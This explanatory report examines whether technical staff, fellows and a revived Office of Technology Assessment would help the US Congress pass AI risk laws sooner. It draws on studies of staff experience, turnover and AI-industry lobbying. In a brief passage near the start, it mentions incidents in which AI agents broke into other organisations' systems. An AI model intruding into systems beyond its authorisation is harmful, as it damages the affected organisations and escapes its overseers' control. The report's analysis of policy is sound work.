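# Does in-house technical expertise make legislatures act on AI risk sooner?

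## What counts as in-house expertise, and what would acting sooner mean?

Legislatures make laws about technologies that few of their members or staff have built or studied. In the United States, campaigners have long blamed this for Congress's slow response to new technology. They want Congress to have more in-house expertise, meaning technical knowledge among the people who work for the legislature. They propose hiring technical staff, bringing in scientists for a year at a time, or rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied new technologies for Congress from 1972 until Congress closed it in 1995. In 2026, their main argument for these changes is artificial intelligence.

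"Congress needs nerds," Kate Kohn wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), an essay that points to that year's incidents of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Kohn quoted Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, who wants to "dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress" so that it can legislate meaningfully. In the Federation's *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman predicted that members who trust a well-run new Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) "will bring their questions early". In 2019, the Harvard Kennedy School had urged Congress to rebuild its expertise so that it could "craft timely tech legislation". Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reported that H.R. 10946 would create a Congressional Office of Technology, possibly with scientists and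 engineers on leave from their usual employers, and would give it two weeks to answer a question. The bill does not specify an amount of funding.

Timing matters more than usual with AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that one AI-related section of a federal law against human trafficking took 435 days from proposal to enactment, while OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 less than 100 days apart. If expert staff could shorten that process by even a few months, it would help a good deal.

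But the advocates are not all making the same claim. Liccardo's is about what members know, and Goldman's is about when they ask. Neither quite claims that a law would arrive earlier, and someone could accept both claims and still doubt that it would.

### Who works for a legislature

Few of Congress's 535 voting members are experts themselves. In 2023, TIME counted three with a computer science degree. Most of the knowledge has to come from people who work for members.

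Personal staff work for one member. They follow bills, brief the member and deal with constituents, but the Congressional Research Service warns against generalising, because each member has broad discretion over how to run an office, and two aides with the same title may do quite different jobs. Committee staff work for a committee and handle its hearings and bills, and each party has its own. The Congressional Research Service's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* treats the balance between the two groups as a clue to whether members do their work individually or together. That balance probably matters for expertise too, because a specialist on the relevant committee sees every bill the committee takes up, while a specialist in a personal office mainly helps one member.

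Support agencies do research for the whole legislature. In the US, they include the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes and has had a technology assessment team since 2019. Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, write in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023) that support agencies differ from personal and committee staff mainly because they must be nonpartisan. Congressional staff seem to value this. In one study that Kornberg and Kinsella cite, even the most ideological staffers trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside sources that shared their politics.

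Fellows are hard to classify as in-house expertise. A fellow is a scientist or technologist who spends about a year in a legislative office, usually paid by an outside organization. Fellows can do much the same work as permanent staff, but the office usually loses their knowledge when the year ends. In slides from July 2025 about working in the Senate, the AI researcher Kiri Wagstaff listed technical analysis of proposed AI bills, ideas for new ones, and training for the office's staff in using AI (Wagstaff 2025). Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself.

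All of these people work within the same procedure. A member introduces a bill, which goes to a committee. The committee may hold hearings, change the text and vote to send it to the full chamber, where the majority party's leaders largely decide whether it gets a vote. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the President then signs or vetoes it. A bill that has not finished when the two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors have to start again. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the path as "rarely predictable", and many bills skip the usual sequence. A bill can be delayed at any of these steps, and technical knowledge helps with only some of them, because an engineer who can fix a bad definition still can't make a party leader schedule a vote.

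### Technical knowledge, procedural experience and numbers

"Expertise" in this debate can mean at least two kinds of knowledge, and people often confuse both with having more staff.

Technical expertise is knowledge of how a technology works. For example, some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that such thresholds may work less well now that developers can also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions. An aide who has trained models would probably notice this problem in a draft. An aide with fifteen years in Congress and no technical background might miss it, but would have procedural experience, such as knowing which chair has to agree and which large, must-pass bill could carry a short AI amendment. Staff size is different from both, since ten more people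 to answer letters would free some time without adding either kind of knowledge.

Most studies of legislative staff measure experience or numbers, largely because payrolls record headcount, salaries and length of service, but not who understands machine learning. The nearest common substitute is a degree, and Kornberg and Kinsella report that only about 2 percent of congressional staff have PhDs. But that figure includes doctorates in fields like medieval history and excludes engineers without one. So a finding that offices with long-serving staff pass more bills is, at best, indirect evidence about hiring technologists.

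A June 2019 policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center concluded that the critical issue for Congress was "not a lack of technical expertise but a lack of absorptive capacity", meaning the ability to take information in and use it. The brief argued that members and staff already had more material than they could handle, and that spending on lobbying had grown sixfold between 1983 and 2013 after inflation. On this view, a good generalist with time to read might do more than a busy specialist. The best reply from advocates of technical hiring is that extra time to read helps less if most of the material comes from the industry, and a reader without technical knowledge may not know which parts to distrust. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. The two sides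 partly agree, since a technical aide is one way to absorb technical information, but they would still hire different people.

M. Anthony Mills, then at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, asked a House subcommittee what problem technical expertise is meant to solve. In Mills (2020), *Testimony concerning prospects for increasing scientific and technical expertise in Congress*, he identifies three answers in the 1972 law that created OTA. These are early warning about what a technology will do to society, reliable information for members who are writing laws or checking on agencies, and independence from the executive branch, which in 1972 had most of the government's scientists. Only early warning is directly about time, and Mills found it largely absent from the debate of 2020, when most proposals were about getting better information to members. A new office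 could succeed at that without making Congress pass its next AI law any sooner.

### Four outcomes

If Congress hires the experts, there are four results to look for, and each needs its own evidence.

Attention is the easiest response for a legislature to produce, and researchers usually measure it by hearings. It can go a long time without leading to further action. Congress held prominent hearings on social media in 2018, and Kornberg and Kinsella wrote five years later that it had still passed no data privacy law.

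The next outcome is bills introduced, which researchers use most often because they are easy to count. Legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 when Transformer reported the figure. But any member can introduce a bill, and most bills go no further.

Laws passed are a better measure, provided that the count separates different kinds of AI law. An AI risk law addresses serious harm from AI systems. Laws that fund AI, promote it or order a study of it do not count. The federal provisions in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* include an AI training programme for government purchasing officials, which may be useful but is not a response to AI risk. A bill that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model clearly is. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals of that type in Congress by early December 2026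 in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

The last outcome is whether the rules take effect before the harm they are meant to prevent. The date of passage is not enough to determine this, because even a strong law can pass early and take effect late. One of those three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim considers its biggest problem.

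Acting sooner means reaching a given step (a hearing, a bill, a law) earlier than the same legislature otherwise would have. Nobody can observe Congress both with and without additional technical staff, so comparing it with the European Parliament, or with its own record on social media, is only a substitute for that comparison.

The number of bills is also a poor measure of how soon a legislature acts. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House and none had reached the floor. A legislature that had passed a single AI risk law two years earlier would have acted sooner, despite having fewer bills to count.

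Years can also pass between a member learning about AI and acting on it. Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote in September 2026 that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and had been hearing about an existential threat "for years" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He had put forward several bipartisan proposals by then, and his bill to license advanced models, the MONITOR Act, came in the week of 4 December. Those four years of learning may well have made the bill better, but it is much harder to know whether they made it come sooner.

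### Why a correlation can mislead

Legislatures, or offices within one legislature, that have more technical staff may act earlier without the staff being the cause, because interest in the technology may have come first. Suppose a senator who already worries about AI hires someone who understands it, and then introduces an AI bill. Because the hire came before the bill, it looks as though the expert caused the bill, when the senator's worry caused both. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, told Transformer that congressional aides keep telling him "my boss wants to do something on AI". In those offices the wish to act came before the knowledge. Goldman's account of OTA is consistent with this, since she thinks it closed because too few members ever used it.

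Other causes can produce the same pattern. A rich state can afford a full-time legislature with a large staff, and is also more likely to have AI companies to regulate and voters who work with AI. A party that favours regulation may both spend more on staff and pass more AI laws. Politics can also delay a well-informed legislature. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) linked the delay in Congress to a lack of consensus and to President Trump's opposition to regulation. More machine-learning specialists on committee staff would not obviously have changed either.

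Advocates like to use findings from a study cited by Kornberg and Kinsella, in which bills with research language were 2.2 times as likely as other bills to get out of committee and 82 percent more likely to become law. The study doesn't establish that evidence persuaded legislators, because sponsors and staff probably put more work, including more research, into bills they expect to pass, and skilled staff may be better at both citing studies and finding votes. It also compares bills that passed with bills that did not, so it doesn't show whether research led legislatures to act sooner.

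Better evidence would come from cases where one group has more expertise than another for some reason other than prior interest. The cleanest method is for researchers to choose at random which legislators get an expert briefing, so that the choice doesn't depend on what those legislators already cared about. A briefing provides much less expertise than an in-house expert does, though. A sudden closure, such as OTA's, takes expertise away from interested and uninterested members alike. But OTA closed just after a new majority had taken over the House, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing the office from everything else that changed. Researchers can also follow aides who move from one office to another and check whether the new office's work changes when they arrive. This holds the person constant, but it doesn't account for an aide who joins a senator because that senator is about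 to act on AI.

No published study appears to trace the full path from technical staff to an earlier AI risk law. Existing research separately examines whether information changes what legislators do, whether experienced staff get more bills passed, and which states pass more AI laws. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* comes closest to measuring timing by counting the days from proposal to enactment, but it does not examine staff. Its count also misses the years before anyone introduced a bill and leaves out every bill that failed. If expert staff got a difficult bill introduced two years earlier, but it then spent an extra year in committee, this measure would make them appear to have slowed Congress down.

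## How could technical staff speed a legislature up, and how could they slow it down?

For a legislature to enact a law on AI risk, someone has to notice the problem, members have to judge it serious, someone has to write text that would work, a majority has to vote for it, and the bill has to survive any veto. Some members introduce a bill before learning about the subject, but separating the steps is useful because technical staff can do a lot at some of them and almost nothing at others.

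### What staff can do at each step

Spotting risks is the staff work closest to the early warning that Congress wanted from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. An aide who understands AI can read a developer's test results and tell a flaw in one product from a weakness that all such systems share. The aide then has to get the boss interested, which takes other skills. For *Taking the Lead*, Hagedorn (2015) surveyed 530 current and former congressional staff and found that they come up with policy ideas and often set the agenda of their office or committee. The staff most likely to do so had a better relationship with their boss, more experience and a larger professional network. A newly hired machine-learning engineer may have none of these.

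Members judge how serious a problem is partly through hearings, for which staff suggest witnesses and write questions. Committees with more senior staff hold significantly more hearings a year, according to LegBranch's *How committee staffers clear the runway for legislative action in Congress*. But that finding is about seniority, and technical knowledge would more likely change what happens in a hearing than how many are held. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 for ideas of the public interest that came from the industry. A knowledgeable aide can question such an idea before the member repeats it.

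Technical knowledge is most clearly useful in drafting. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework for the most capable AI models, the Great American AI Act, which Transformer reported was nearly 270 pages long. Any office that wants to amend the bill has to work out which developers its definitions cover, whether a company could escape them with a trivial change, and whether the tests the bill relies on exist yet. An aide who can answer these questions in an afternoon saves the office a round of calls to outside experts. It is hard to know how many months this saves in total.

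Party leaders and committee chairs matter much more than staff in building a majority, but staff knowledge can affect votes indirectly. *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress* presents evidence that ordinary House members look to committee leaders and staff for cues on floor votes, and that these cues change how they vote, particularly within the same party. A specialist on the relevant committee could therefore affect the votes of members they have never met, but only if the chair listens to the specialist first.

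Technical staff can help least when a bill faces a veto. They can check whether a compromise proposed by the White House would keep the bill effective, but they can't make a President want regulation, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The best evidence on which stages of lawmaking staff affect most comes from *Puppetmasters or Pawns* (Kao and Ji, 2025), which used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022 to follow about 2,800 aides who changed offices. If an office produces more bills after an aide arrives, and the aide's old office produces fewer, the aide probably deserves some of the credit. Kao and Ji then compared offices above and below the median and estimated how much of the gap came from staff and how much from the member's office itself. Staff accounted for 49 percent of the gap in bills introduced, but only 20 to 25 percent of the gap in bills that left committee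 or passed the House.

But the share rose again to roughly 40 percent for bills that became law, so staff influence doesn't steadily decline as a bill advances. Kao and Ji suggest that negotiating with the Senate and the White House takes manpower and connections, which personal staff can provide. Neither is technical knowledge. The figure for laws is also less reliable than the others because few bills become law, and the study leaves out committee staff, who do much of the work in the middle stages. Technical staff still seem most likely to have an effect in the early steps.

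### Lobbyists already do some of this work

Congress can get technical help without hiring anyone, because companies supply it for free. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly give research, political intelligence and labour to members who already agree with them, rather than trying to change legislators' minds. This help lets those members do more of what they already wanted to do. It would also explain why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, who don't need persuading. Like the Belfer Center, Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators lack capacity more than information.

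In their theory, an in-house expert can replace a lobbyist, and matters most to members whose bills no lobbyist wants to help with. A company will readily explain to a friendly member how to write a light disclosure rule, but it is much less likely to help write a rule that lets the government stop its next model. The political scientists Anthony Madonna and Ian Ostrander, writing in Good Authority about cuts to congressional staff, described an older case in which a defence contractor's lobbyist claimed that a bill on Pentagon purchasing included "word-for-word adaptations" of language the lobbyist had suggested.

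AI companies now spend heavily on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech company. For the second quarter, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports $5.99 million for Meta, $3.57 million for Google, $2.69 million for Microsoft, nearly $2 million for Anthropic and $1.2 million for OpenAI, a quarterly record for OpenAI at the time. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The watchdog group POGO did its own count in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists at six AI companies in the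 first quarter.

These totals include a lot of lobbying unrelated to AI risk. Meta's lobbyists, for example, also worked on children's online safety and energy infrastructure. Using a narrower measure, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record.

Advocates of technical hiring argue that without their own experts, lawmakers rely on company briefings. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them "understand what they're not being told". This is a good argument for independence but a weaker one for speed, because staff who do their own research may take longer than a lobbyist who arrives with the text already written. Company help might also occasionally speed up an AI risk law, since Anthropic's lobbyists worked on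 AI safety standards and POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight.

### Why experts might slow things down

Technical staff could slow a legislature down because people who know a subject well often see more ways to be wrong about it. Suppose a member reads that a chatbot gave someone useful advice on making a pathogen, and wants to ban such models. A generalist aide might draft a bill within a week. A specialist would ask whether the advice was better than a search engine's, whether anyone can test for that reliably, and whether a ban would cover models that people can already download. These are the right questions, but answering each one can take months. The specialist might instead conclude that the danger is worse than the news report made it sound, and push the member to move faster.

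Waiting can also be sensible when better information will arrive soon, a bad law would be hard to undo, and little harm will happen in the meantime. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, said in the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025) that "super incomplete information" makes it hard for lawmakers to develop a coherent set of AI rules. A good adviser might tell them to wait. But people who expect severe harm from AI within a few years don't accept that little harm will happen in the meantime. Technical staff can improve a member's estimate of that harm, but they are unlikely to settle an argument that also divides researchers.

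Many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies that a law would regulate, and Congress can't match their pay. Those who do come to Congress may bring the industry's view of what is practical, and some will hope to go back or to become lobbyists. Fellows whose funding has links to the industry raise a similar worry. Even staff with no such ties have to learn from the companies. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) describes research on government agencies in which regulators move towards an industry's preferences in exchange for its information. Legislative staff who depend on a company for access to its models could plausibly do the same.

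The hardest problem for the speed argument is that staff can't supply political will. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A member who fears that money may vote against a bill they fully understand. Congress also doesn't seem to be short of bills. POGO cited a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. The House bills that Saxena followed had stalled after committee. Some of those bills may be badly written, but if a lack of legislative text were the main obstacle, at least the good ones would probably get a vote.

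Lack of will also limits hiring. Kosar told Transformer that Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes but doesn't seem to want to spend more. Voters give it little encouragement. In a 2014 survey that Madonna and Ostrander reported, about 92 percent of those with an opinion agreed that Congress had too many staff.

### Can a law come too early?

Early rules for a fast-changing technology can be bad because legislators write them for the systems they have seen, and changing them later takes another majority. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training may already be going out of date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that what lawmakers learn about a changing industry quickly becomes outdated, and that the largest technology firms have the budgets, lawyers and technical knowledge to shape the text in their favour. If so, technical staff who helped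 pass a law quickly could leave the public worse off than slower staff would have.

Parinandi's history of electricity regulation gives the argument some support. In the early twentieth century, American cities regulated electricity companies, and elected politicians held prices so low to please voters that the companies couldn't afford to improve their equipment. But these bad early rules were not permanent, because the companies went to state governments, which set up public utility commissions.

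Instead of waiting, a legislature can pass an early law that it expects to correct. It can require companies to report test results and incidents, let an agency update the technical thresholds, and make the riskiest provisions expire unless lawmakers renew them. Reporting rules also give legislators information that they wouldn't get by waiting, because the companies hold it. And a rule that is possible now might not be possible in five years. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI companies will probably gain political and economic power, lobby against restraint, and perhaps use their own systems to influence public opinion. Parinandi was more hopeful about renewable energy, where policymakers eventually caught up with the technology, but he warned that the AI industry has fewer players, who will be hard to move if they all agree.

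This reply works well for reporting rules. It is weaker for hard limits on what companies may build or release, because a badly set limit does damage before anyone corrects it, and the agency in charge of corrections may come to favour the industry. Technical staff would be useful in both cases because they can identify which parts of a bill will go out of date, which is a good reason to hire them even if they never speed up a law.

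### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the answer depends on the later steps. Suppose that in any year a legislature has a 0.5 chance of noticing a problem and taking it seriously, a 0.5 chance of producing workable text, and a 0.2 chance of passing it into law. If all three have to happen in the same year, the chance of a law that year is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 percent. At a constant 5 percent chance per year, the average wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years.

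Suppose technical staff raise the first two chances to 0.8. In the last row of the table, their caution also halves the chance of passing.

| | Noticing | Drafting | Passing | Chance of a law each year | Average wait | Chance of a law within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technical staff | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% | 20 years | 23% |
| Technical staff | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 12.8% | about 8 years | 50% |
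| Technical staff who add caution | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.4% | about 16 years | 28% |

On these numbers, the law passes sooner with the staff, even when they make it harder to pass. But the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that their chances never change, whereas a serious AI accident would probably raise all three chances at once. Its most important assumption is that the legislature starts over every year, forgetting the problem and throwing away the draft.

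In Congress, sponsors can reintroduce the text of a bill that died. So suppose instead that each step, once done, stays done, and that the legislature takes the steps one after another, with each needing at least a year. The average waits then add up. Without technical staff, the law takes 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 years on average. With them, it takes 1.25 + 1.25 + 5 = 7.5 years, which saves only a year and a half. If caution halves the chance of passing, the law takes 1.25 + 1.25 + 10 = 12.5 years, longer than without the staff. Even a fall in that chance from 0.2 to about 0.15 would cancel the gain.

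The second version is probably closer to how Congress works. It is much less encouraging for advocates of technical hiring, because most of the waiting happens at the last step and speeding up the first two can't save much time.

### How to tell the two cases apart

If technical staff speed a legislature up, an office that gains an expert for some reason other than its own interest in AI should hold its first hearing and introduce its first bill earlier than a similar office without one. Its bill should then get through committee at least as fast as the other office's. If the lead disappears before the final vote, the expert mainly changed the early steps.

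If technical staff make legislators more cautious, offices with experts would still notice problems early, but they would introduce more bills that order a study and fewer that bind companies, or they would withdraw proposals after technical objections. To tell useful caution from the industry's influence, a researcher could compare aides who came from AI companies with aides who came from universities, in offices with similar politics. If technical staff don't affect timing, laws should cluster after accidents and changes of party control in both well-staffed and poorly staffed legislatures.

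Failed bills would be especially informative. Researchers could find out where each AI bill in the current Congress stalled. More technical staff might well have helped if most bills stalled because their definitions didn't work or nobody could answer a technical objection, but would have made little difference if the text was ready and the leadership never scheduled a vote.

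## Do experienced staff and low turnover get more done?

Nobody seems to have sorted failed AI bills by why they stalled. The closest research links House payroll records to the bills each member introduced. These studies cover all subjects, so they bear on AI only indirectly. But if good staff made no difference to ordinary bills, there would be little reason to expect technical staff to speed up the hard ones.

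### How many staff there are, and how long they stay

The House had 9,247 staff in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, which counts names in the House telephone directory because there is no official tally. About 6,700 of them worked in members' personal offices, or roughly 15 per member. Fewer than nine of those 15 were in Washington, down by one since 1977.

House committees lost far more staff. Their numbers fell 38 percent, from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023. Most of the drop came in 1995, the year OTA closed, when they lost about a third of their staff. Staffing has never returned to its old level.

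Petersen and Wolanin (2023) found in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* that Senate committees also shrank in the 1990s but, unlike House committees, later rehired. They ended the period with slightly more staff than they started with. Senate committees now employ about as many people as House committees do, although the Senate has less than a quarter as many members.

| | 1977 | 1994 | 1995 | 2022 |
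|---|---|---|---|---|
| House members' offices | 6,556 | 7,284 | 6,502 | 6,585 |
| House committees | 1,891 | 1,947 | 1,258 | 1,178 |
| Senate committees | 1,084 | 1,094 | 915 | 1,194 |

These totals include press officers and receptionists, so the number of people who work on policy is smaller. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation had 71 staff in 2022 to cover all three subjects.

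Pay depends a lot on the type of office. In 2024 the median legislative assistant in a House member's office, who typically follows several subjects and helps draft bills, earned $78,605 in 2025 dollars, while the median professional staff member on a House committee earned $120,873, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025). Committees would therefore find it easier to hire a technical specialist. LegiStorm (2026), a company that sells data on Congress, put the median for all congressional staff at $74,357 in 2025, before year-end bonuses.

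In the data that Kao and Ji used, which run from 2016 to 2022, the average House aide spent just over two years in Congress and held any one job title for 1.3 years. Turnover rose by 55 percent in 2021, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The House responded by raising office budgets by 21 percent and setting a minimum salary of $45,000, but 2022 was still the second-worst year for turnover since at least 2001, according to *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst* (Hetrick, 2023). Turnover is lower in the Senate, which scored 0.29 in 2025 on LegiStorm's turnover index, compared with 0.72 for the House. The index gives more weight to the departure of better-paid aides. Republican House offices had nearly 75 percent more turnover than Democratic ones that year, largely because their aides left to join the new administration.

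Many of those who leave become lobbyists. LegiStorm counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45 percent more than in 2024. Another LegiStorm count, which includes former members of Congress, reached a record 866.

There are also fewer beginners to replace them. Omar Awan found in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that House offices had 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and aides in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025. Offices filled some of the gap with interns, more than 5,750 in 2025, but only 13 percent of interns since 2009 have stayed on or come back. This could matter a good deal later, because Congress can only have aides with ten years' experience if it hired them ten years earlier and kept them.

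### Scoring members by what happens to their bills

The best-known study of staff experience is *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman, 2018). It measures each House member's success with the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which Volden and Wiseman had designed.

The score tracks the bills a member sponsors in one two-year Congress through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the House, and enactment. At each stage, a commemorative bill, such as one that names a post office, counts a fifth as much as an ordinary substantive bill. A "substantive and significant" bill, meaning one that got serious press coverage, counts twice as much as an ordinary substantive bill. Volden and Wiseman then calculate the member's share of all the bills that reached each stage. A law adds far more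 to the score than an introduction does because so few bills become law. They scale the result so that the average member scores 1. Over the years studied, first-term members averaged 0.61 and committee chairs 4.66.

Crosson and colleagues combined these scores with records of House personal staff for the Congresses from 1997 to 2014. Most of their tests compared the same member across different terms. This matters because members who care more about legislation would both hire better staff and pass more bills.

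The first measure of experience was the total number of years an office's legislative aides had spent in Congress. For the average member, more years were associated with a slightly higher score, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The number of legislative staff and the amount an office spent on them made no detectable difference either. Committee chairs and members in their first two terms did gain from experienced staff. Chairs control which bills their committee takes up, so a skilled aide can get more done, and new members may need someone who knows how the House works.

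Their second measure was the tenure of the single longest-serving legislative aide in the office. That mattered for nearly everyone.

| Group | Effect on score of five more years of experience in total | Effect on score of five more years for the longest-serving aide |
|---|---|---|
| All members | no clear effect | 17% higher |
| Committee chairs | 14% higher | 36% higher |
| Members who are not chairs | no clear effect | 14% higher |
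| First-term members | 11% higher | not tested separately |

The two measures probably give different results because five aides with a year each have the same total experience as one aide with five years, but the office with the one experienced aide is likely to be better at passing bills. In 2013–14, the longest-serving legislative aide in an average office had seven years' experience, and just under a quarter of members had an aide with at least ten. First-term members had less than half as much total staff experience as other members, though they were among those who stood to gain most from it.

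*Do Experienced Legislative Staff Promote Effective Lawmaking?*, the Center for Effective Lawmaking's press release about the study, described "a clear positive relationship" between total staff experience and a member's ability to advance bills. The study doesn't support that claim for the average member. It better supports the release's recommendation that Congress try to keep its most experienced legislative aides, instead of raising staff numbers or pay across the board.

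Comparing the same member at different times only partly addresses the worry that keen legislators simply hire better staff, although Crosson and colleagues claimed that it "fully counters" this worry. A member's interest can change, and someone who has just decided to push hard on a subject might look for an experienced aide that same year. Aides may also stay longer with a member who is winning. The worry applies in full to the tests on first-term members, which compared different people because each member has only one first term.

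A bigger problem is that these results can't predict what Congress as a whole would do, because the score is relative. If every office kept its best aide for another five years and the House passed twice as many good bills, the average score would still be 1. Floor time is also limited, so an experienced aide may get a bill onto the calendar partly by pushing someone else's off it. The study is good evidence that such aides help their own boss, but it can't show whether the House would pass more laws if every office had one or if the House hired more staff.

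### Following aides from one office to another

Kao and Ji tracked aides as they moved between offices because aides' names don't appear on bills, and an office that introduces a lot of legislation may have skilled staff or a member who would be productive with any staff.

To tell the two apart, they adapted a method that economists had developed for separating the effect of workers on wages from the effect of the firms that employ them. From 2.9 million House payments they identified 732 representatives and roughly 15,000 staff, including the 2,800 or so who changed offices. Their basic equation is

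*y*(j,t) = sum of *α*(i) for every aide *i* in office *j* + *γ*(j) + *τ*(t) + *ε*(j,t)

Here *y* is the number of bills from office *j* in quarter *t*, *α* is what an individual aide adds in any office, and *γ* is what the member's office adds regardless of who works there. *τ* covers anything that affects all offices in the same quarter, such as an election, and *ε* is everything else.

Suppose, for example, that office A produces 20 bills a quarter and office B produces 10. An aide moves from A to B, and then A produces 17 and B produces 13. The aide seems to add about three bills a quarter. With enough moves, the same reasoning gives an estimate for every aide who has changed offices. If the aides in A together added eight bills a quarter before the move, and those in B added four, then staff accounted for four bills of the ten-bill difference between the offices, or 40 percent.

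Kao and Ji's actual estimates of the staff share of the gap between high-output and low-output offices were close to that. Their simplest version gave 49 percent, and a version that treats the aides' effects as draws from a common distribution gave 37 percent. They summarize the share as "at least 40%". It rose to 63 percent when they included aides who had never changed offices, so the true figure may well be higher.

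The estimated effect is also concentrated in a few aides, who each add about as much as a member of Congress does. The median aide adds almost no bills, which makes sense because only about a quarter of personal staff do legislative work at any given time. Legislative assistants and legislative directors add a lot more than staff in other jobs. An aide who becomes chief of staff adds much less than before, probably because the job is mostly running the office.

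An aide's effect appears in the quarter they arrive and disappears from their old office in the quarter they leave. At least for the number of bills, this makes it seem less likely that a technical expert could pass on what they know before moving on.

The low staff share in the middle of the process, 20 to 25 percent, comes from the simplest version of the model and has wide margins of error. In the version with a common distribution, the share was 44 percent both for bills that left committee and for bills that passed the House, and 53 percent for bills that became law. The evidence that personal staff matter mainly at the drafting stage is therefore weaker than the headline chart suggests.

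### What the method assumes

In the equation, aides' contributions simply add up. Kao and Ji tested a more flexible version and got a similar staff share, 43 percent, but also found that staff and members depend on each other. A superb team working for an ineffective member produces less than a good team working for a good member. If the same is true of technical knowledge, placing experts in offices at random would be a mistake, since an expert whose boss has no interest in AI would probably get little done.

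The method also assumes that aides don't join an office just as it is about to produce more bills anyway. Kao and Ji found no change in output before aides moved, which rules out slow trends but not a sudden change, such as a member becoming a subcommittee chair and hiring a talented aide the same month. They therefore also looked at moves less related to the new office's plans, such as those of aides who joined another office in the same state after their boss lost an election. The estimated staff share for these moves was 85 percent, but it was so uncertain that Kao and Ji treat it only as a sign that their main estimates aren't too high.

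Anything that moves with an aide to a new office counts as part of the aide's contribution, including friends in other offices and any lobbyist who brings the aide ready-made bills. Kao and Ji say this plainly, but it is easy to forget when reading that staff "write" 40 percent of the difference.

The measure of output is also generous. Kao and Ji counted the bills a member co-sponsored on the day they were introduced, about 16 a quarter on average. Some of those bills probably came mostly from another office, and an aide with a wide network might raise the number just by getting their boss's name on more of them. But the results were broadly similar in most tests when Kao and Ji used a version of the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which gives much more weight to bills that advance, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on co-sponsorship counts.

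### Does experience matter after all?

Kao and Ji also tested whether aides become more productive the longer they stay in Congress, but couldn't detect any gain. Members do improve, and one with 20 years in the House is about twice as productive as a newcomer. More productive aides tend to leave sooner, by about five months for an aide one standard deviation above average.

Neither Kao and Ji's study nor Crosson and colleagues' finds that total staff experience helps the average member. Their apparent disagreement is about the longest-serving aide, whom Kao and Ji didn't study separately. A veteran may be no better than a bright newcomer at producing bills to introduce, but much better at getting a bill through committee and onto the floor, which counts heavily in the Legislative Effectiveness Score. It's also possible that the aides who last ten years were good from the start and learned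 little on the job. Retaining them would help in either case, but Congress could create more of them by persuading ordinary aides to stay only if aides improve with experience.

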